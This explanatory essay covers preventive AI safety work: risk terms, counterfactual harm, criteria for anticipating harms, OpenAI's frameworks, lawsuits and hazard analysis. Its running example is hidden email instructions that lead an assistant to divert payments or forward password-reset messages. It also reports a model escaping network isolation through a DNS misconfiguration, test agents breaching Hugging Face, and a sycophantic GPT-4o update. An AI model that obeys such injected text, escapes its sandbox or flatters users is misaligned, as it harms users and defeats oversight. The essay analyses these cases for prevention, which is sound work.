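# Preventive AI safety work: what a safety team should anticipate, and how to judge work whose success is that nothing happens

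## What preventive safety work is, and why its results are hard to see

Preventive AI safety work is what an AI developer does to find and reduce a harm before it reaches anyone. The developer tries to foresee the harms a system could cause, tests for them, builds protections, decides whether the system is ready for wider use, and then watches for early signs of trouble. Aviation and medicine have done similar work for much longer, and they have a clearer idea of what counts as safe. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond that grew out of a January 2023 workshop, observes that an aircraft is safe if it arrives, keeps its passengers unharmed and does not damage the environment. A "safe" AI system could mean one that does no harm, one that does more good than harm, or one that does less harm than whatever it replaced. The paper identifies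 prediction as the main difficulty, because a record of past failures helps developers avoid repeating them but does little to protect against new kinds of harm.

Suppose an AI assistant reads users' email, can make payments for them, and carries out 50 million tasks a month. It is vulnerable because an email may contain text meant for the assistant rather than the user, such as a line in tiny type telling it to pay an invoice into a new account. If 1 task in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction like this, the assistant encounters 5,000 a month. If it obeys 20% of them without any protection, it takes 1,000 harmful actions a month. These figures are invented, and a real developer would seldom know any of them so exactly.

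### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever has | The assistant tends to obey instructions hidden in messages |
| Exposure | How often the system meets the situation in which a given harm is possible | 5,000 tasks a month contain a hostile instruction |
| Incident | An event in which harm occurred or the system breached an important safety limit | The assistant pays a fraudster from a user's account |
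| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a late catch | The assistant sends the payment, but the fraudster mistyped the account number and the bank returns the money |
| Safeguard | Anything a developer puts in place to make a harm less likely or less severe | The user has to confirm any payment to a new recipient |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place | Some users confirm payments without reading them |

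The OECD guide *Name it to tame it* treats risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. A count of harmful actions is therefore an incomplete measure of residual risk, because it leaves out severity. If the confirmation step stopped nine in ten of the assistant's harmful actions, 100 a month would remain, and the residual risk would be much greater if each emptied an account than if each made a small payment. Developers use the term "residual risk" when they decide on releases. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's residual risk before it recommends to the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

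Exposure is easy to overlook because it can grow while the system stays the same. If the assistant's traffic doubled and the two rates did not change, it would take 2,000 harmful actions a month. Participants in the workshop that Einarsson and colleagues describe gave scale as much weight as the direct impact on each person harmed. Their example was a social media feed that makes one user slightly unhappier, which looks minor until the feed reaches millions of people a day.

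Official bodies define these terms differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD paper behind the guide, reserves "incident" for actual harm and counts near misses as hazards. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a definition from federal law that also covers violations of security policy and events that "imminently" jeopardise a system or its information. The payment that the bank returned would probably be an incident under this definition but not under the OECD's. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. Two organisations can therefore publish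 very different incident counts for the same events, so readers have to check the definitions before comparing the counts.

Counting a breached safety limit as an incident, even when no harm followed, also captures events that a definition requiring actual harm might miss. For example, on 20 September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to get around the network isolation meant to keep it off the internet, and gained limited access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

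### Prevention, response and the three stages

Incident response starts when something has gone wrong, or appears to have. Nelson and colleagues divide cybersecurity work into six functions. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Govern, Identify and Protect fall outside it and cover setting policy, understanding the risks and running safeguards. For the assistant, requiring confirmation of new recipients is preventive work, while tracing a fraudulent payment, refunding the user and warning others is response.

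Detection counts as prevention when a monitor spots a hostile instruction in time to hold the payment, and as the start of a response when it flags a payment made the day before. Prevention and response also inform each other. Under an older model, a team drew lessons after an incident and used them to prepare for the next one. Nelson and colleagues replaced that model and now advise sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them, because recovery often takes weeks or months.

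People disagree about how much experience of a harm developers need before they can prevent it. Einarsson and colleagues put prevention last in a sequence of five steps, after identifying harms, mapping them to types of system, quantifying them and remedying those that already exist. They held that developers could not prevent harm in new systems until they had remedied it in existing ones. That order works for harms that recur often and do limited damage each time, but it works poorly for harms that would be intolerable even once. Much of the work at AI developers now concerns harms of the second kind.

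A developer can prevent harm at three stages: research and training, internal use, and release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses these stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has strong models try to break out of the sandboxes. When employees, and later customers, use a model for practical tasks, the model needs wider access, and the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

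The research stage belongs on the list because models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach a "High" capability threshold, and during development for those that reach "Critical", regardless of any plans to release them.

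Internal use of a model can expose failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long stretches. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

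For the email assistant, the developer might first train the model to ignore instructions inside messages, then let employees try it on their own mailboxes with a low spending limit, and finally add the confirmation step and live monitoring for the public release. A weakness that the team finds during training takes some extra training time to fix, but users lose money if the team finds it only after release.

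### One outcome out of two

Whether any of this made a difference depends on a comparison. Write H(1) for the harm that occurs in a given period with the preventive work, and H(0) for the harm that would have occurred in the same period without it. The harm prevented is

H(0) − H(1).

Only H(1) ever happens. H(0) is the counterfactual, what would have happened had the developer not done the work, and nobody can observe it.

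Suppose the assistant's developer adds its safeguards and then finds 100 harmful actions in a month. We know the safeguards prevented 900 only because the invented example sets H(0) at 1,000. A real team would see only the 100. H(0) could have been 1,000, but it could also have been 110, in which case the safeguards prevented only 10. The difference can even be negative, for instance if a safeguard blocks so many legitimate rent payments that it causes more harm than it stops.

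Statisticians know this problem well from medicine. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives the example of a person who either takes a drug or does not. The drug's effect is the difference between the person's outcome with it and their outcome without it, and at most one of these can be observed. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. *Causal Inference* (2025) presents it as a problem of missing data, since at least one of the two values is missing for every person. Researchers usually get around it by comparing the average outcome of many people who received the treatment with that of many who did not.

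That approach suits the assistant because it handles millions of similar tasks. It does not suit a danger that could occur only once, across a whole company or country, because there is no second company or country in the same position to compare with. Even with many users, what happens to one may depend on who else is protected. If most mailboxes are well defended, attackers may give up altogether, or they may concentrate on the rest. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* notes that in such a case each unit has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two, where N is the number of units. With three users, there are eight combinations of protected and unprotected. The harm among a few unprotected users is then an unreliable guide to what would happen if nobody were protected.

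### What a quiet period can mean

Preventive work aims for a record with no incidents, but such a record is hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant runs for a year and its developer records no incidents. There may have been no real hazard, because nobody sent hostile instructions or because the model would have ignored them even without safeguards. In that case H(0) was zero and the safeguards prevented nothing. Or the work may have succeeded, in which case H(0) was large and H(1) was zero.

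The developer may also have been lucky, in that the risk was still present but no incident happened that year. Luck cannot plausibly explain a year without incidents if the hazard would otherwise cause 1,000 a month. But if the hazard would cause only about one every ten years, a year without incidents is likely with or without safeguards.

The remaining explanation is that harm occurred and nobody recorded it. A user may never question a modest payment to a plausible supplier, or may complain to the bank instead of the developer. Public records can also have gaps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is one party's allegation in a new lawsuit, and the article does not establish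 how many of the 80 incidents the public already knew about. If the allegation is true, a list compiled from well-known cases could miss many incidents.

A developer that mistakes luck for success keeps a weak safeguard, and one that concludes too quickly that the hazard was never real may remove a safeguard that was working. Several explanations can also be true at once. Some evidence helps to separate them. For example, hostile instructions keep arriving in users' mail however well the safeguards work, so the assistant's developer could count them there. Finding 5,000 a month would show that the exposure was real, but not how many the model would have obeyed without safeguards.

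### The prevention paradox and the preparedness paradox

Even successful prevention tends to get little support. Two separate ideas explain why, and people often confuse them, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the prevention paradox in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, which began as a lecture in 1984. He distinguished the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its rate in a population. One prevention strategy protects the people at highest risk, and the other tries to lower the risk for everyone. The paradox concerns the second strategy. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, a 2026 paper on drug prevention, restates it: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, and public support for it may be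 weak as a result.

The assistant's 1,000 harmful actions in 50 million tasks amount to one in every 50,000. Someone who gives it 50 tasks a month would suffer one about every 83 years, on average. A confirmation step could prevent hundreds of harmful payments a month across all users, but almost every user would notice only an extra click.

Rose also warned that when everyone in a population is exposed to the same cause, comparing the sick with the healthy will not reveal that cause, only the signs of who is more susceptible. The assistant's users all share such a cause, because the model obeys text in emails for every one of them. Comparing defrauded users with the rest might show that the victims receive more invoices, but it would not reveal the shared cause.

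In the preparedness paradox, people prepare well for a danger, little harm follows, and observers wrongly conclude that the danger was exaggerated and the preparation unnecessary. People often make this argument about the year 2000 computer problem. Those who did the work also get little credit. *The paradox of prevention* (Chapman, 2001) contrasts doctors, who receive gifts and letters from grateful patients, with the "nameless road safety committee" that no one thanks for sparing them an injury.

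Rose's paradox would persist even if everyone knew H(0) exactly, because the benefit is real but small for each person. A developer can answer it by reporting the total benefit and keeping the burden on each user low. The preparedness paradox arises because people treat H(0) as if it were close to H(1), and only evidence about H(0) can correct them. A safety team can't defend its work just by citing this paradox, because a team that averted a disaster may look the same afterwards as one that was unnecessary.

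Anyone who does or judges this work therefore needs to know which harms the team should have anticipated, what standard to judge its response by, and how to estimate the harm it prevented.

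## Deciding which harms a safety team must anticipate

A safety team can't prepare for every imaginable harm, so it needs a list of harms to prepare for and a rule for what goes on it. Without a rule, the team may prepare for whatever was last in the news, and nobody can judge afterwards whether it was reasonable to leave a harm out. The team can find candidates through red teaming and other methods of identifying hazards, then use the rule to decide which to keep.

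### A test for inclusion

Five questions are enough for most candidates:

1. Precedent: has this harm happened with a similar system?
2. Capability: can the system do what the harm would require?
3. Exposure: how often will the system meet the situation in which the harm is possible?
4. Severity and reversibility: how bad would the harm be, and could anyone undo it?
5. Position: can the developer prevent it in a way that others can't or won't?

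A safety team should anticipate a harm only if it could plausibly happen, judging by either past cases or the system's capabilities. Past cases are good evidence, but their absence proves little about a new kind of system. OpenAI accepts in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. High exposure can make up for low severity, and vice versa, so a small harm belongs on the team's list if it happens often enough. An irreversible harm belongs there at a much lower exposure, because the developer can't fix the first case and learn from it. If the developer can't prevent a harm, the team should leave it off the list and tell whoever can.

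The table applies the test to three harms of the invented email assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Question | A hidden instruction diverts a payment | One hostile message reaches every mailbox on the same day | A genuine seller takes a payment and never delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Yes, with other assistants that read outside text | None | Yes, in ordinary trade |
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Yes, the assistant can pay such a seller |
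| Exposure | 5,000 tasks a month | Perhaps once in several years | A few thousand payments a month |
| Severity and reversibility | Usually modest; banks recover some of the money | Up to $600 million in a day, mostly unrecoverable | Small; card issuers often refund it |
| Position | Yes, through training and the confirmation step | Yes, only the developer can halt all payments at once | No, the developer can't tell which sellers will default |
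| On the list? | Yes | Yes | No |

The $600 million estimate assumes that a million users each give the assistant 50 tasks a month, for a total of 50 million. If the model obeyed the message in 20% of mailboxes, it would make 200,000 payments, assumed to be $3,000 each. A team that worked only from past incidents would miss this harm. Undelivered goods meet the tests of precedent, capability and exposure, but card issuers and marketplaces are far better placed to deal with them. That would change if the developer let the assistant recommend sellers.

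### How OpenAI draws the line in writing

Developers that publish their criteria usually do so for a much narrower set of harms. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

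- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can run tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat in the area would reach the level defined above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

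Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. OpenAI placed five more areas in a second tier called Research Categories, including a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction and its ability to undermine its own safeguards. Some of these need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the protections against the tracked risks.

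Unlike the test above, OpenAI's criteria omit exposure, because a single event of this size would be intolerable. The "net new" criterion almost reverses the question about precedent, since it excludes harms that people already cause without AI unless AI changes their scale, their cost or who can cause them. Measurability is the hardest criterion to defend. It makes sense in a document that ties the company's actions to test results, but a danger can be just as serious when nobody knows how to measure it. The Research Categories partly answer that objection by including such dangers until they can be measured.

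In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models. This expressly includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework.

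The newer framework covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for all of these except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It expects to deal with many manipulation risks by monitoring models after release rather than testing them beforehand. A harm can therefore be on the framework's list and still may get little attention before launch.

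### The harms below the thresholds

Most of what goes wrong for individual users falls outside both documents. The assistant's worst day would cost $600 million, which is below the $1 billion figure. Its ordinary fraud, at a thousand diverted payments a month of $3,000 each, would cost users $36 million a year. The total would pass $1 billion after 28 years, but no single incident would have caused it.

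Real cases involve deaths as well as money. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, 31, in February 2026. Her parents allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model she used.

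The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI has other safety measures for harms below its threshold. In practice, these harms are the responsibility of the people who write the rules for model behaviour, enforce the usage policies and review accounts. They have their own thresholds. Wan's parents point out that under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on medical advice has less authority.

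OpenAI uses a different threshold for calling the police. In June 2025 it closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for breaking its policies on violent content, but decided that her conversations did not show an "imminent and credible" risk. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she returned to the service through a second account and killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he regretted that the company had not alerted the police. In court, the company argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

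When nobody inside a company is clearly responsible for such harms, outsiders pursue them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and their examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A developer that lists only the harms in its catastrophic-risk framework will therefore miss many of those most likely to lead to legal claims against it. It needs a separate list of everyday harms, each with an owner and a test before launch.

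### Foreseeability and the Hand formula

Negligence law has long dealt with which harms a person should have guarded against. It requires a defendant to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, meaning the general kind of harm that a reasonable person in the same position would have recognised as a risk. Harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant could not have predicted the particular victim or the exact chain of events.

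Someone is not liable for a harm just because they could foresee it. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman standing outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls that far perhaps six times in 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club could foresee such an injury but was not negligent, because the chance was so small.

The American judge Learned Hand put this kind of weighing into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with no attendant aboard. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

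B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent a 5% chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should take the precaution.

This assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, its benefit is $2.5 million, and it is still worth the cost. If it removes only a third, the benefit falls to about $1.7 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere. A safety team should always compare a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected loss.

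The formula is less helpful when nobody knows the probability, as is usual with a new AI system. If experts put the chance of the harm anywhere between 0.5% and 10%, the expected loss lies between $500,000 and $10 million, and the formula supports either decision. A team can still work out the break-even probability, which here is 2%, and ask whether it has good reason to believe the true figure is lower. This is often easier than estimating the probability itself.

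Irreversible harm is a deeper problem for the formula, which treats a 5% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $5 million. This is reasonable for a company that takes many such gambles and can pay for the ones it loses. It is much less reasonable when the loss is a death, which no payment reverses, or a catastrophe that would leave no further gambles to average over.

The people who pay for a precaution may also differ from those who suffer the loss. If courts made the developer pay for only 30% of its users' losses, its own expected loss in the example would be $1.5 million. It would save money by skipping the $2 million precaution, even though users and the developer together would be worse off. A developer can also make the opposite error by adopting a safeguard that costs it little but blocks thousands of legitimate payments, because B should include what users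 lose. A team that uses the formula should count everyone's costs, and say when counting only the company's would change the result.

### What Raine v. OpenAI alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. The case depends partly on what a developer can foresee about one user, as opposed to users in general. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's conversations in real time and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

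The *First Amended Complaint* describes Adam's decline as a predictable pattern that OpenAI's systems tracked but never stopped. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), his parents also allege that Altman made proper safety testing impossible by moving up GPT-4o's 2024 release to compete with Google. In October 2025 they added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before Adam's death. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that this changed the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

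OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it.

If the figures are right, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the general harm was unforeseeable, since it had built a system to detect it. Whether it should have foreseen this death is a harder question. An automated score is different from a person's knowledge, and judging fairly would require knowing how many other users had similar records and how many of them were in danger. Hindsight also tends to make warning signs look clearer than they were. Because detection was already in place, the added burden in Hand's formula was mainly acting on the results. The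 parents want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of self-harm. That would be a small burden for OpenAI, but it could cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to, and the calculation should include that harm too.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. That May, the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) identified several unsettled questions, including whether ChatGPT is a product at all. OpenAI calls it a service, which could take it outside product liability law. Bernard and Hendrix reported that by October, lawyers for four new plaintiffs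 expected their cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Soon after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI released an unrelated update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) gives an unusually frank account of the mistake.

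The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

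Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, a small share of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those who received it seemed to like it. Experts at the company also tried the model by hand. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

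The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and some testers' unease, and it went with the numbers. It began the release on 24 April. By 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It said the testers had sensed something its measurements missed, and that it had failed to appreciate how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to add sycophancy to its tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative.

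Sycophancy would have easily passed the test for inclusion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had found it in five leading AI assistants and shown that human raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. A huge number of people were exposed to it, and only the developer could prevent it. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, but the company did not turn those discussions into a test that could stop a release.

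### Learning from release or anticipating more beforehand

People draw opposite lessons from this episode. Some conclude that the system worked, because real use exposed within days a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed it. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving the safeguards as it learns. Its post *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, makes the case for it. OpenAI once expected very capable AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so all it could do was practise for that moment. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. In that case, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, while society has time to adapt.

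There are good arguments for this approach. Testers can't reproduce the variety of millions of users, and a developer that waits until it has imagined every harm will wait indefinitely, while users go without the benefits. Mistakes made with a weak system also do less damage than the same mistakes made later with a strong one. OpenAI cites its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, a text generator weak by current standards, as an example of excessive caution.

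Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that an OpenAI post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, March 2025). His objection is about the burden of proof. A developer can release in small steps and still require good evidence of safety before each one.

David Robinson went further in his Atlantic essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (3 October 2026). He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he wrote that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures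 grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports. People Matters quotes him asking for layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that inevitable human errors do not lead to disaster. He thinks new rules will not be enough without a change of culture.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. This answers the charge of recklessness better than it answers Robinson's main point, because a pause like the 11-day one after a model got around its network isolation in September 2026 comes only after something has gone wrong.

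Robinson's comparison also has a weakness. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, in Tom's Hardware, points out that the nuclear power and aviation industries learned much of what they know from accidents, so they too went through a long period of trial and error. AI developers can still learn from the redundancy those industries built afterwards, and from their knowledge that some accidents do far too much harm to serve as lessons.

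Sorting harms by whether they can be reversed narrows the disagreement. Releasing in steps suits harms that the developer can see and stop by withdrawing an update, but not harms that would be intolerable even once. OpenAI concedes this in its own criterion of "instantaneous or irremediable" harm. The breach of Hugging Face happened during a test, which also weakens the assumption that a developer limits the damage by limiting who can use a model. Robinson has the better argument for harms like this.

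### One team or many specialists

A list of harms has little effect unless someone is responsible for each harm and someone is responsible for the whole list. Companies can give that work to one team or spread it among specialists, and in August 2026 a dispute arose over which OpenAI had done. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over this work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

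An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team, and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin noted that both accounts describe specialists who are each responsible for one subject, and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The accounts differ on whether a single team still exists, and an outsider can't tell from a reporting line. An executive who oversees three specialists might examine how the risks they cover combine, or might only receive three separate reports.

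Spreading the work across teams has advantages. A biologist and a security engineer need different knowledge, and specialists who sit with the people building a system hear about changes early. A central team's review can also become an obstacle that everyone else tries to get past. But some dangers arise only when abilities are combined. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. If different specialists assessed those two abilities, each might rate one as manageable and miss the danger of the combination.

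The email assistant would have this problem on a smaller scale. A payments specialist could handle ordinary diverted payments mostly alone. But a single message that reaches every mailbox involves the mail filter, the model and the payment system, and the owner of each might reasonably expect one of the others to stop it. That harm needs one named owner with the authority to halt all payments on the day it happens.

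## Finding hazards before anything has gone wrong

A team can apply the test for inclusion only to the hazards on its list of candidates, and few AI developers describe how they draw up that list. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at leading developers' published safety frameworks and found mentions of workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way to identify hazards. Older industries have several systematic methods. Each works well for some kinds of hazard and badly for others, so a team usually needs more than one.

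### Searching past incidents

The easiest way to start is to look at what has already gone wrong in comparable systems. The team behind the invented email assistant would first list the features its product shares with other systems. The product reads text written by strangers, acts with the user's authority, moves money and relies on a person to approve some of its actions. The team would then search a public collection such as the AI Incident Database for each feature, because a search for "email assistant" alone would miss most of the useful cases. For each case, it would ask what would have to be true for the same thing to happen in its own product.

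For example, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions caused an AI agent to read private files and publish their contents. The equivalent for the assistant is an email that tells it to find the user's password-reset messages and forward them. A team thinking only about payments could easily overlook this hazard. The search produces a list of cases, each with a sentence on how it could recur.

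*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) lists six sources of harm that a team can use as prompts for such a search: systems built to do harm, misuse, attacks on a system, errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended in a setting that doesn't suit it. Hoffmann derived the six from more than 200 incidents in the database, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

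The prompt about oversight is especially useful for the assistant. In one of Hoffmann's cases, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as possible cheating. Human reviewers still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled people's visas as a result. The assistant's confirmation step also relies on people to overrule a machine, and they may agree with it instead.

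Past incidents are a poor guide to harms that attract no press coverage or have no precedent, such as the message that reaches every mailbox. Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalism and so overrepresents whatever gets attention. It also leaves out harms that build up gradually, with no single event to report. But old failures remain relevant longer than one might expect. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected publicly reported failures of language-model applications, tested whether current safeguards would have prevented them, and found a significant gap in protection.

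Software can do some of the matching. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents and returns the five most relevant. It scores each incident on how similar its description is to the product's and on shared features such as the type of technology and the intended users. In paired comparisons, a language model picked the tool's recommendations over a generic baseline's 86.2% of the time. Another language model had supplied the relevance ratings used to train the tool, so the figure mostly shows that language models rated the matches as relevant. It does not show that those harms later occurred. The 21 people who tried the tool noted that the original features left out factors including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. A team that searches by hand should compare those too.

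### Going through the components with FMEA

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system one component at a time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe four steps. The analyst sets the scope, lists the ways each component can fail, works out the effects and possible causes of each failure, and scores it.

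The assistant's components include the mail reader, the model, the contact list, the payment connection and the confirmation screen. The confirmation screen might fail to appear, show the wrong recipient, or treat no answer as a yes. The effect of the last failure is that a payment goes out while the user is asleep, and the cause might be a timeout setting that an engineer copied from the calendar feature, where approving by default did no harm. The analysis produces a table with a row for each failure, which engineers can check easily because every row names a part that someone maintains.

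FMEA is good for finding broken parts and missing checks, but it is much weaker when every part works as designed. When an instruction hidden in an email diverts a payment, the mail reader has delivered the text correctly and the payment connection has paid the account it was given. An analyst could list "obeys text from strangers" as a failure of the model, but the procedure doesn't prompt them to think of it. The model is also a single component with too many ways to fail to list, so a row labeled "model produces wrong output" covers most of the danger while explaining very little about it.

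The scoring also has a flaw. Analysts commonly rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection score means the failure is hard to catch. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first. Suppose the assistant occasionally misreads an account number and sends a house deposit to a stranger, and more often pays a small bill twice. The amounts in the table are invented.

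| | House deposit goes to a stranger | Small bill paid twice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 9, 3, 2 | 3, 6, 4 |
| Risk priority number | 54 | 72 |
| Loss each time | $50,000 | $50 |
| Failures a month | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share that nobody catches in time | 10% | 40% |
| Expected loss a month | $250,000 | $100,000 |

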